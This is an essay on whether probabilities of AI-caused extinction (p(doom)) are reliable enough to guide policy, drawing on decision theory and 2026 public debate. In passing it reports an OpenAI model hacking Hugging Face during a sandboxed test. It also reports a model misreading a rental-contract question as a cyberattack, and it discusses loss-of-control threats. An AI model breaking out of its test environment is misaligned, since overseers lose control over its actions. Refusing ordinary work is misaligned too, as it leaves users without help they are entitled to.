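If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask to see their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use this example in their argument against p(doom), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, to show that a probability isn't credible without evidence.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it.
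2. Only three things can justify a probability to a doubter: past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or the proven record of the person making the judgement.
3. For human extinction caused by AI, all three are missing.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on probabilities of that event.

This is the middle form of the principle, applied to a single hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold the strong form. They largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, and they call their objection empirical, so better evidence could remove it. They do not object to forecasting extinction as research, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, as the weak form requires, but not to stop publishing. They also welcome forecasts in AI policy when the event is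 less remote, such as a score on a test of AI ability or an effect on jobs.

The demand for justification comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release their AI models openly owes an explanation to the companies and to everyone who would have used the models, while someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think an explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly.

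Taken literally, the principle would rule out much of what governments do. Going to war and closing schools early in an epidemic both rest on judgements that reasonable people reject. A more plausible version would require officials to give reasons that opponents can examine, even if some opponents remain unconvinced. This weaker version still supports withholding a number, because "an expert feels that it is about 10 per cent" gives opponents no reasons to examine.

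But a restriction can also rest on reasons other than a probability, as the airline's "no file, no flight" rule would. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, p(doom) cannot support restricting AI, but any other arguments for restriction still have to be judged on their merits. They also write that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because such policies are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That conclusion does not follow from the four steps and needs a separate argument.

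### Past cases and the reference-class problem

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past accidents the insurer uses. That is precise enough for the insurer. People looking for a reference class for human extinction caused by AI have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of them because none bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, and whether people would lose control of it.

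One reply is that every estimate has this trouble. The captain with the missing file belongs to the class of all airline captains, the class of captains with missing files and possibly the class of captains with forged certificates, and each class presumably has its own accident rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem and usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also arise for the other main accounts of probability, including Keynes's logical account and the subjectivist account of Ramsey and de Finetti. If so, regulators of drugs and reactors also rely on disputable classifications, and the lack of one correct class cannot by itself disqualify p(doom).

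Narayanan and Kapoor concede most of this. They describe the difference between car accidents and extinction as one of degree, and say that in practice the analyst always picks the reference class by intuition. Their argument therefore depends on how much the answer varies between classes that a reasonable person might pick. An insurer can stay in business if the answer varies by 20 per cent, but for AI extinction the answers differ by orders of magnitude. Hájek's conclusion also helps them in one respect, because it implies that a forecaster cannot escape the problem by explaining that the figure is only a credence. Subjectivists have a version of the problem too.

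Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for many predictions made at once, but cannot solve it for the probability of one individual event. Insurers cope because they make many predictions. An insurer with 100,000 drivers will notice if young men in sports cars keep crashing more often than predicted, and can regroup them. Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody could use the outcome to correct the grouping.

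Defenders of forecasting answer that governments already have to think about unprecedented events. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet officials must judge whether a given step would make another nuclear war more likely. Numbers can help people keep track of such judgements. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 45 per cent in late January. It reached 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. This is a weak precedent for p(doom), because armies have often massed on borders, and within a few months everyone could see who had been right.

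A better argument for numbers is that people can check them for consistency even without data. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million. They also think there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid, and that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their original total. Vague words would have hidden the mistake. But checking for consistency helps the forecaster and the debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept those uses of numbers. Three consistent numbers can all be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so consistency would give a company facing a ban no more reason to accept them.

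### What a theory would have to supply

Astronomers can estimate the risk from a civilisation-ending asteroid although nobody has recorded one. They use thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend that relationship to larger impacts. They also use nuclear test data and physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor regard asteroids as the exception among existential risks, and think the method works because the system is purely physical.

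Even a large record of past harm can be too little to estimate the risk of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes research that catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal recommends not taking this figure seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation has to cross seven more. Even a slight downward bend in the curve could make the answer 1,000 times smaller. With AI there are far fewer deaths to count, and they involve systems unlike the ones people fear.

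Narayanan and Kapoor discuss theoretical attempts to predict how much computing power a human-level AI would need, which assume that it needs about as much as a brain. They find the assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids. Even a perfect prediction would address only whether such an AI can exist, not whether people could control it.

One of their readers raised another difficulty, which a better theory might not remove. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk if nobody intervenes, and then how much a deflection programme would reduce it. There is no such baseline for AI. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. Any estimate of p(doom) therefore depends on a guess about how companies and governments will behave. A minister deciding on a restriction needs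 to know how much it would change the probability, and two people who agree on p(doom) may disagree completely about that.

### Judges without a record

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only judgement. In a large tournament in 2022, some judgements of the chance that AI causes human extinction differed by a factor of at least 100. The wording of the question seems to matter even more. titotal reports surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that this happens by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. These were laypeople, and experts' answers might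 depend less on the wording. But the respondents probably had no definite credence before they were asked.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a proven record can make up for an unexplained judgement about extinction risk, as it can for a doctor whose hunches usually turn out right. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would prepare for it, because skill at one kind of forecast does not imply skill at the other. Nobody can score extinction forecasts afterwards either, and a habit of overstating the probability of rare events hardly affects ordinary scores.

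Forecasters reply that short-term questions about AI can show who understands the technology. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they dismiss AI's dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor should accept part of this argument, since they think that skill at predicting AI milestones carries over to later milestones. A good record on milestones is a reason to trust someone's forecast of whether superintelligence is coming, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecast of whether it would kill everyone.

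Forecasters can also build a track record by predicting smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Events at the lower end may well happen, which would let researchers check those forecasts. The terrorism curve gives reason to doubt that such checks can reveal much about the upper end.

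The premise that all three supports are missing therefore holds for a precise figure, but some relevant evidence exists. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during a test in an isolated environment, had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That surely bears on whether people can keep control of more capable systems, but nobody knows how to turn it into a probability of extinction.

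### Does unreliability cut both ways?

Another reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted the policies to also help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated something like this in a footnote. People are using high estimates to justify taking away freedoms, so in their view those people carry the burden of evidence and must also answer the suspicion that their numbers are too high. If anyone used low estimates to justify restrictions, they would deserve the same scrutiny.

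This is a coherent rule for deciding who bears the burden of proof, but it provides no information about the danger. It also competes with the rule that Taleb and colleagues proposed, which places the burden on whoever wants to take an action that might ruin everyone. An AI company and the people exposed to its products can each say that the other side is imposing something on them without proof. Both rules are meant for cases where nobody can estimate the risk, so the lack of an estimate does not help to choose between them. The choice depends on how someone weighs lost freedom against exposure to harm, and on how reversible each would be. Extinction is permanent, while a ban on open models can be lifted, though a year of lost research or a failed company may not be recovered.

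The footnote also doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. It supports not restricting without evidence, but their claim is a positive one about the same probability they consider impossible to estimate. They could still be right, because Keynes allowed that people can compare probabilities without measuring them. But by the standard they set for everyone else, they would need to give reasons for the comparison that a sceptic can inspect.

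Something similar applies to their charge that the published estimates are inflated, for which they give several reasons. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving zero to something that then happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side. titotal describes another bias, which feels like modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may consider it overconfident to put the chance of a Yellowstone supereruption in the next 50 years below 5 per cent, though the best scientific figure is about one in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

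A critic can find that the process behind a number pushes it upwards without having an estimate of the true value. Similarly, a shopper who sees an empty scale reading 200 grams knows that it reads too high without knowing what the apples weigh. It is harder to conclude that the number is too high overall, because something else may push it down. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but say they find these less persuasive and set them aside. The Yellowstone answer looks inflated only because geologists have a figure to compare it with, and there is no such figure for AI.

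In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor do seem to have a rough estimate. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their limit for the label near one in 7,000. Few people could set a limit there without some idea of which numbers are reasonable, even though such a limit is not a forecast. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and opposes treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Anyone who accepts that picture has a good reason to find a p(doom) of 10 per cent far too high. But plenty of informed people reject it, so the claim that p(doom)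 estimates are inflated is about as controversial as the estimates themselves, and the argument for keeping p(doom) out of policy is stronger without it.

### What listeners hear

A separate argument for withholding applies to anyone with an audience and makes no assumption about the legitimacy of government. Most probabilities people hear, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure. So when an expert gives a probability within their own field, listeners naturally assume that it came from one too. If it did not, the expert has misled them, even if the number is an honest report of the expert's credence.

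*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) describes a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust, then later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, and learning that 0.05 per cent was the adviser's sincere subjective probability would not help much. The client had relied on the figure because it seemed to come from a calculation.

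The argument became a public quarrel on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human goals, replied in support. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He considered existing models low-risk, but said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

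The estimate changed as others repeated it. Maxwell's headline dropped "greater than", and the opening paragraph added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* used both "chance" and "could", so a literal reader might think Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI would be *able* to kill everyone. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk changed the deadline from the next decade to 2030 in an article urging people not to trust such numbers.

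Even Hubinger's original post was hard to interpret, because nobody could tell from it whether "greater than 10 per cent" meant 11 per cent or 80. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, points out that Hubinger had previously put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because the post's figure has no upper limit and existential risk usually includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control.

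Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but there is nothing comparable for AI extinction. Gold also noted that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years at the two companies. Their youth is a poor reason to reject the number, since Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has given a range of 10 to 20 per cent. The lack of evidence affects all three equally. Harford quotes Hinton calling 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

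Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure is a hunch with a percent sign, backed by the speaker's reputation rather than data. That is accurate, and Hubinger more or less admitted it with the words "I personally think". The dispute is over whether ordinary readers noticed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that they understood the figure differently from how his colleagues would have. Inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but to the public it sounded like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

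Listeners could have misjudged how worried Hubinger was or why he was worried. They seem to have judged the degree of worry correctly, since he was trying to raise an alarm and they took it as one. The argument from communication applies only if they misjudged his reasons, and there is little evidence that they did. Gold, Shendruk and Valentine all give plausible accounts of what the public assumes, but none of them asked people how they thought Hubinger had arrived at his figure.

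Some critics also suspected a sales pitch, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Wright sees some truth in this. Drake Thomas, another safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared. The argument from communication does not depend on who is right, because listeners who mistake a guess for a measurement are misled whether or not the guess is sincere.

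### Saying it without a figure

Valentine considers four ways to avoid the misunderstanding and finds a drawback in each. Speakers can explain at length that no good model exists and then give the number, but people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation. They can say "a small but serious chance", which omits the estimate. They can quote the median answer from a survey of researchers instead of their own, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider such surveys misinformative and Shendruk says that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Or they can decline to give a probability and say only that the risk is far too high and should be the top priority for policy, which Valentine thinks conveys hardly anything.

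Calling a risk "far too high" without giving a number still seems informative. It places the risk above the level at which the speaker would act, which is what a regulator with a fixed limit needs to know. The speaker still owes listeners a reason, but the reason can be about the hazard. The most useful part of Hubinger's post was arguably the statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, because outsiders can question Anthropic about it and the answer does not depend on anyone's p(doom).

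Other people raised the alarm without giving a number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Axios, Christiano also expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment. Others can dispute both the mechanism and the condition in that claim. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the chance of extinction is not zero and that he has never known how to put an exact number on it. He is honest about lacking a basis for an estimate, but "not zero" would also be true of extremely unlikely events.

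Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI, and his example would apply even to an accurate number. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast may have been perfect, but they had not considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes at all, or on laptops and game consoles.

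The mathematician Timothy Gowers argues for taking a risk seriously without putting a number on it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted more people to think about it. He hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously, but emphatically does not try to persuade them that any particular position on the risk is right. He works through the arguments in layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone at first, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies. Readers who dismiss the danger because of one of the first objections learn that they still have to deal with the later arguments.

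This avoids both complaints about Hubinger's post, because there is no figure to mistake for a measurement and a sceptic can examine every step. It is less helpful to a government deciding how much to spend, or whether to halt a project a company has already paid for. Gowers does use one number when he explains why mathematicians might join in. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation needs no estimate of the total risk, but nobody has any better evidence for the 0.1 than for Hubinger's 10.

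## The argument that refusing a number still implies one

Gowers agreed to advise the new institute without first deciding how likely extinction is. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, and he knew he had given AI much less thought. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in, would say that he must still have assigned extinction a probability, because he spent time on the institute that he could have spent on something else. Ramsey thought that people bet in this way all their lives. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough. On this view, a person who withholds an estimate still acts on one.

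### How choices fix a credence

Suppose an engineer claims to have no credence about whether a certain dam will fail in the next 50 years. A Bayesian offers her a choice between two tickets. One pays €100 if the dam fails. The other pays €100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, and the Bayesian can vary the number of red ones. She will take the dam ticket if none of the balls are red, as long as she thinks failure is possible, and the urn ticket if all of them are. If she switches at 30 red balls, her credence in failure is 0.03, even though she claims to have none.

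Savage (1972) generalized this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A person whose preferences obey his postulates chooses as if they had assigned exactly one probability to each event and a numerical value to each outcome, and always picked the option with the highest average value.

The changeover point exists only if the engineer can compare the tickets. Savage's first postulate includes this assumption, called completeness, that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or finds them exactly equal in value. Suppose the engineer cannot decide between the dam ticket and an urn with 30 red balls, and still cannot decide when the urn has 40. Savage treats two options as equivalent if a person prefers neither. The dam ticket is then equivalent to both urns, so the urns must be equivalent to each other, but she would rather draw from the one with 40.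 Savage's postulate therefore rules out her indecision. An engineer who is undecided everywhere between 5 red balls and 200 has no single credence.

Savage considered allowing people to find some options incomparable. He admitted that this would fit the feeling of vacillating, which people may be reluctant to call indifference. But he guessed that it would prove "a blind alley" that took away much of the theory's power and made it hardly more realistic. He added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Later work, such as *Decisions Without Ordering* (2012), did explore the idea, although the philosopher Adam Elga has argued that people with such gaps in their preferences will sometimes turn down bets that together guarantee a profit.

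Savage's defence of the first postulate was mostly introspective. When he noticed that he preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. Many people would feel the same. But the engineer's preferences are incomplete rather than circular, and Savage gave no comparable reason to think that a rational person must complete them.

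### Credences that guarantee a loss

The best-known argument for the Bayesian view concerns credences a person already has. Suppose the engineer, wary of committing herself on thin evidence, gives the dam a 0.2 chance of failing and a 0.7 chance of holding. She should then be willing to sell, for €20, a ticket that pays €100 if the dam fails and, for €70, a ticket that pays €100 if it holds. If a bookmaker buys both, she collects €90 but must pay out €100 whether the dam fails or holds, so she loses €10. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.7, the bookmaker would sell her the same tickets for €110, and she would again lose €10.

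A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. A bookmaker can construct one against anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability, for instance if the chance they give to one or the other of two incompatible events differs from the sum of the events' separate chances. With suitable limits on the bets allowed, odds that obey the rules never guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing. De Finetti made it the foundation of the theory, and called credences "coherent" if nobody could exploit them in this way.

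The argument is weak as a warning about money, because the engineer can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that if buyer and seller swapped places, the same bets would give her a certain *gain* of €10. Ramsey and de Finetti both had a better point in mind, that incoherent credences are a kind of inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly €100, so the engineer's price of €90 is an error even if nobody ever takes advantage of it.

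But the engineer made the error by naming prices at which she would both buy and sell. *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) defines probability through such prices, and *De Finetti on Uncertainty* notes that he describes the bettor as "obliged to evaluate" the exchange. Without that obligation, she could offer at most €1 for the ticket on failure and refuse to sell it for less than €20. For the ticket on the dam holding, her limits would be €80 and €99. Buying both tickets would cost her at most €81, and selling both would bring in at least €119, so no combination of the two can guarantee her a loss. The sure-loss argument therefore counts against inconsistent numbers but not against declining to give an exact one.

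De Finetti was less rigid than his reputation suggests. In a 1938 review of Keynes, he still thought that each individual must be able to compare any two probabilities. But people who share certain assumptions may agree on some comparisons and not others. He wrote that outside a strictly subjective theory it "would not be at all irrational" to say that the disputed probabilities cannot be compared. This fits the middle form of the principle, which concerns what a public authority may do with a number that citizens dispute.

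### The bet nobody can refuse

An engineer can refuse to bet on whether a dam will fail, but the dam's owner has to either reinforce it or leave it alone. Savage gives the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it straight into the bowl risks spoiling the other five, while breaking it into a saucer first means washing the saucer. The cook may not know how often eggs are rotten, but still has to choose what to do with the sixth.

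Let a precaution cost C and fully avert a loss L, and let p be the probability of the loss without it. Someone who takes the precaution pays C. Someone who skips it loses pL on average. An expected-loss minimiser, who chooses whatever has the lower average cost, therefore skips the precaution only if

pL < C, or p < C/L

apart from ties. If C is 10 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.01. At a probability of 0.02, skipping costs 20 on average and the precaution is a bargain. At 0.005, skipping costs 5 and the precaution is too expensive. So an official who declines to estimate the risk and also declines to spend the 10 is acting as if the probability were below 1 per cent. If the precaution removed only half the risk, the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

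The same arithmetic applies to the captain without a training file. If cancelling the flight costs €100,000 and the airline counts a crash as a loss of €1 billion, cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is above one in 10,000. A duty manager who lets the plane leave "without taking a view" makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below that.

That is a serious objection to anyone who treats a missing estimate as permission to do nothing, but it is much weaker as proof that the manager had a number in mind. The flight's departure is compatible with any credence between zero and one in 10,000, so it sets only an upper limit. Further choices could narrow the range. For example, an official who refuses a precaution at a price of 10 but would pay 2 for it acts as if the probability lay between 0.2 and 1 per cent. But institutions are seldom offered the same precaution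 at several prices.

An observer also has to know how bad the decision maker thinks the loss would be. If the official counts it as 200 instead of 1,000, skipping the precaution implies only that the official puts the probability below 5 per cent, and nobody can tell from the choice alone which figure the official used. Some people follow a rule that needs no probability, such as "no file, no flight", instead of minimising expected loss. And if only the head of operations can cancel a flight, nobody can infer the duty manager's opinion from its departure.

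If someone takes a precaution against an enormous loss, we can infer almost nothing about how likely they think the loss is. Suppose Gowers would give up his time to save one life on average. With about eight billion lives at stake, he should join the panel if doing so lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in eight billion, so his joining is consistent with nearly any view of the danger. We can infer far more when someone refuses an easy precaution against extinction, because a person who minimises expected deaths could refuse only if they thought the precaution would make practically no difference.

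### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that do not fit any single credence. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. Somebody draws one ball, and the four bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | €100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | €100 | 0 |
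| III | €100 | 0 | €100 |
| IV | 0 | €100 | €100 |

Most people prefer I, where they know that 30 balls win, to II. Most also prefer IV, where they know that 60 balls win, to III. Suppose a bettor with both preferences has credences r, b and y in red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II means that r > b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y > r + y, so b > r. No values of r and b satisfy both inequalities, whatever the urn contains and however much the bettor wants the €100.

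The choices also violate what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. If two options pay the same under some outcome, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Without the yellow column, III is identical to I and IV to II, so anyone who picks I over II should also pick III over IV.

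One reason to think the usual pattern is a mistake is that it can cost a bettor money for nothing, though only if they judge each bet in isolation. Somebody who holds bets II and III together will receive exactly €100 whichever ball comes out. If they prefer I to II, they should be willing to pay a euro to swap them, and if they prefer IV to III, they should be willing to pay another euro. After both swaps they hold I and IV, which together also pay exactly €100, so they are €2 poorer. A bettor who sees both swaps coming can refuse them. Someone who cares about knowing the odds has a good reason to look at all their bets together, since unknown odds in one may cancel those in another.

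Savage compared his postulates to logic, in which people also make slips and usually want to correct them when somebody points them out. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, saw that their choices conflicted with the postulates and decided to keep the choices. Savage had already conceded that he could not really refute someone who knowingly broke the postulates because they went against that person's taste.

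In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) went further and argued that we cannot dismiss people's actual behaviour as irrelevant to how they should choose, because Savage's case relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. This seems right at least for completeness. Advising people to make their preferences consistent presupposes that they have preferences, and the survey respondents whose estimates of extinction risk plunged when the wording changed probably had none. Bayesians can still recommend that people form some, but that is advice about how to think rather than a discovery about what people already believe.

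### When someone else knows

Ellsberg's bettor does not know how many balls are black, but whoever filled the urn may know. Experiments suggest that people most like to bet when they know the probabilities, less when nobody can know the missing information, and least when somebody else can. In standard Bayesian theory, the three bets are worth the same if the bettor's credence is the same, because only the probability of winning counts.

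People are least willing to bet when someone else has relevant information that they lack. People who live near a chemical plant are in this position when the company has the accident records and they do not. Their extra reluctance could be resentment, but it could also be good sense. Someone who knows what is in an urn can choose which bets to offer, and will not sell a ticket on black at a low price if most of the balls are black. The buyer should therefore infer something from the offer, much as Milgrom's buyers infer something from a seller's silence. A Bayesian can accept reluctance that arises this way, because the offer has changed the buyer's credence. Bayesian theory has trouble explaining only the reluctance that remains when the informed person could not have influenced the bet, for instance because the bettor picked the colour.

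### Probabilities for one-off events

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends giving probabilities to events such as a Mars landing before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI this century. Alexander argues partly that words are too imprecise. A panel of rocket experts might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and use the same words for the Andromeda galaxy, which would need entirely new physics. Finer adjectives could separate the two, but he argues that they would do the job of percentages less well. Percentages can also matter for decisions, since a space agency may want to act differently on a 5 per cent chance than on a 25 per cent chance.

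Alexander also denies that a number should convey how much its author knows. He gives three examples: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unspecified process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily divided into "heads" and "tails". The chance of heads is 50 per cent in each. Likewise, "no" is a fine answer to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied thoroughly, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has suggested. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

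Asking works between friends but is harder for a newspaper reader, which is why the weak form of the principle puts the duty to explain on the person who publishes. The amount of evidence also affects what to do next. Spending money to examine a fair coin before betting on it is pointless, but examining the biased one may be well worth the money.

Alexander's most interesting argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 per cent, that number has properties that an arbitrary figure such as 38 per cent lacks. Events they give a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, the team revises the number sensibly as news comes in, and an oil trader would make more money by relying on it than on a random one. Alexander sees no point in refusing to call it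 the chance of impeachment. He says that anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

Alexander then gives his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, which is 20 per cent. That figure does not meet all of his own criteria. It can change with the news, but forecasters do not converge on it, and nobody can profit from its accuracy over many similar cases. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. That is a good reason to let people state such numbers, though a government would need more than clarity to rely on them.

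Alexander also writes that somebody with no knowledge at all of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50 per cent. That answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or do neither would give each a third, and so would give extinction a lower chance only because of the wording. Alexander's better point is that nobody is that ignorant. He argues that most technologies have not destroyed the world, but that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode, disputes all five of his arguments without defending the frequency theory, and emphasises being explicit about assumptions. The walnut comparison is explicit and supports a ranking, but a sceptic would want to see how one gets from that ranking to 20 per cent.

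### Is the difference only one of degree?

Other defenders of numbers deny that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty marks any boundary. Nobody can be certain of the probability of rolling a six, because the die might be worn or swapped. At the other extreme, nobody is wholly ignorant of how many people the next new virus will kill. It is more likely to kill fewer than a million people than more than a trillion, because the world's population is far below a trillion. If every probability is partly known and partly unknown, there is no point at which a decision maker should stop weighing probabilities and switch to a different method.

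Knight would have accepted much of this, since he saw gradations too. The argument is a good objection to anyone who claims to know *nothing* about a harm, and to the strong form of the principle if that means having no opinion at all. But the virus example establishes only a comparison, and Keynes accepted that comparisons can be made without numbers. The range from zero to a million deaths could include every figure that matters to a health minister. A difference of degree can also be large enough to justify different treatment. Whether a risk is estimable depends on the decision, so the line between estimable and inestimable risks can move from case to case and still be clear in each one.

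The argument also does not extend to outcomes that nobody has imagined. The astrophysicist Jaffe, in *Knightian Uncertainty*, separates these from possibilities that people know about but cannot yet put a probability on. A broad enough model and enough data will eventually supply a probability for the known possibilities, but unimagined outcomes are not in the model, so a Bayesian can only stay open-minded and enlarge it after the first surprise. Savage faced the same limit. He wrote that planning for every possible state of the world would be "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot do it even for a picnic. They have to work with a small, simplified world, and he knew of no general rule for choosing one. Assigning a credence to every event therefore covers only the events in the small world that somebody has chosen.

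### When the answers may come too late

People who withhold an estimate usually hope to make a better one later. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now of the research organisation Resolution, thinks this hope is misplaced for AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, and expects what people do over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He is "not claiming precision", and uses the figure to convey that several basic disputes about AI remain open. He does not expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course, and he wants AI development paused now.

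Irving gave some of his reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI. He said that all the evidence so far comes from systems that are weaker than people in many ways, and he expects something to change when training passes the human level and people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. At Google DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. After the team taught it to write poetry, it still gave inoffensive answers to questions but readily wrote appallingly racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would be better at applying such lessons to new tasks. Irving thought that might be true but would not rely on it, and mentioned that Claude Fable, one of the strongest models available, had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible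 cyberattack.

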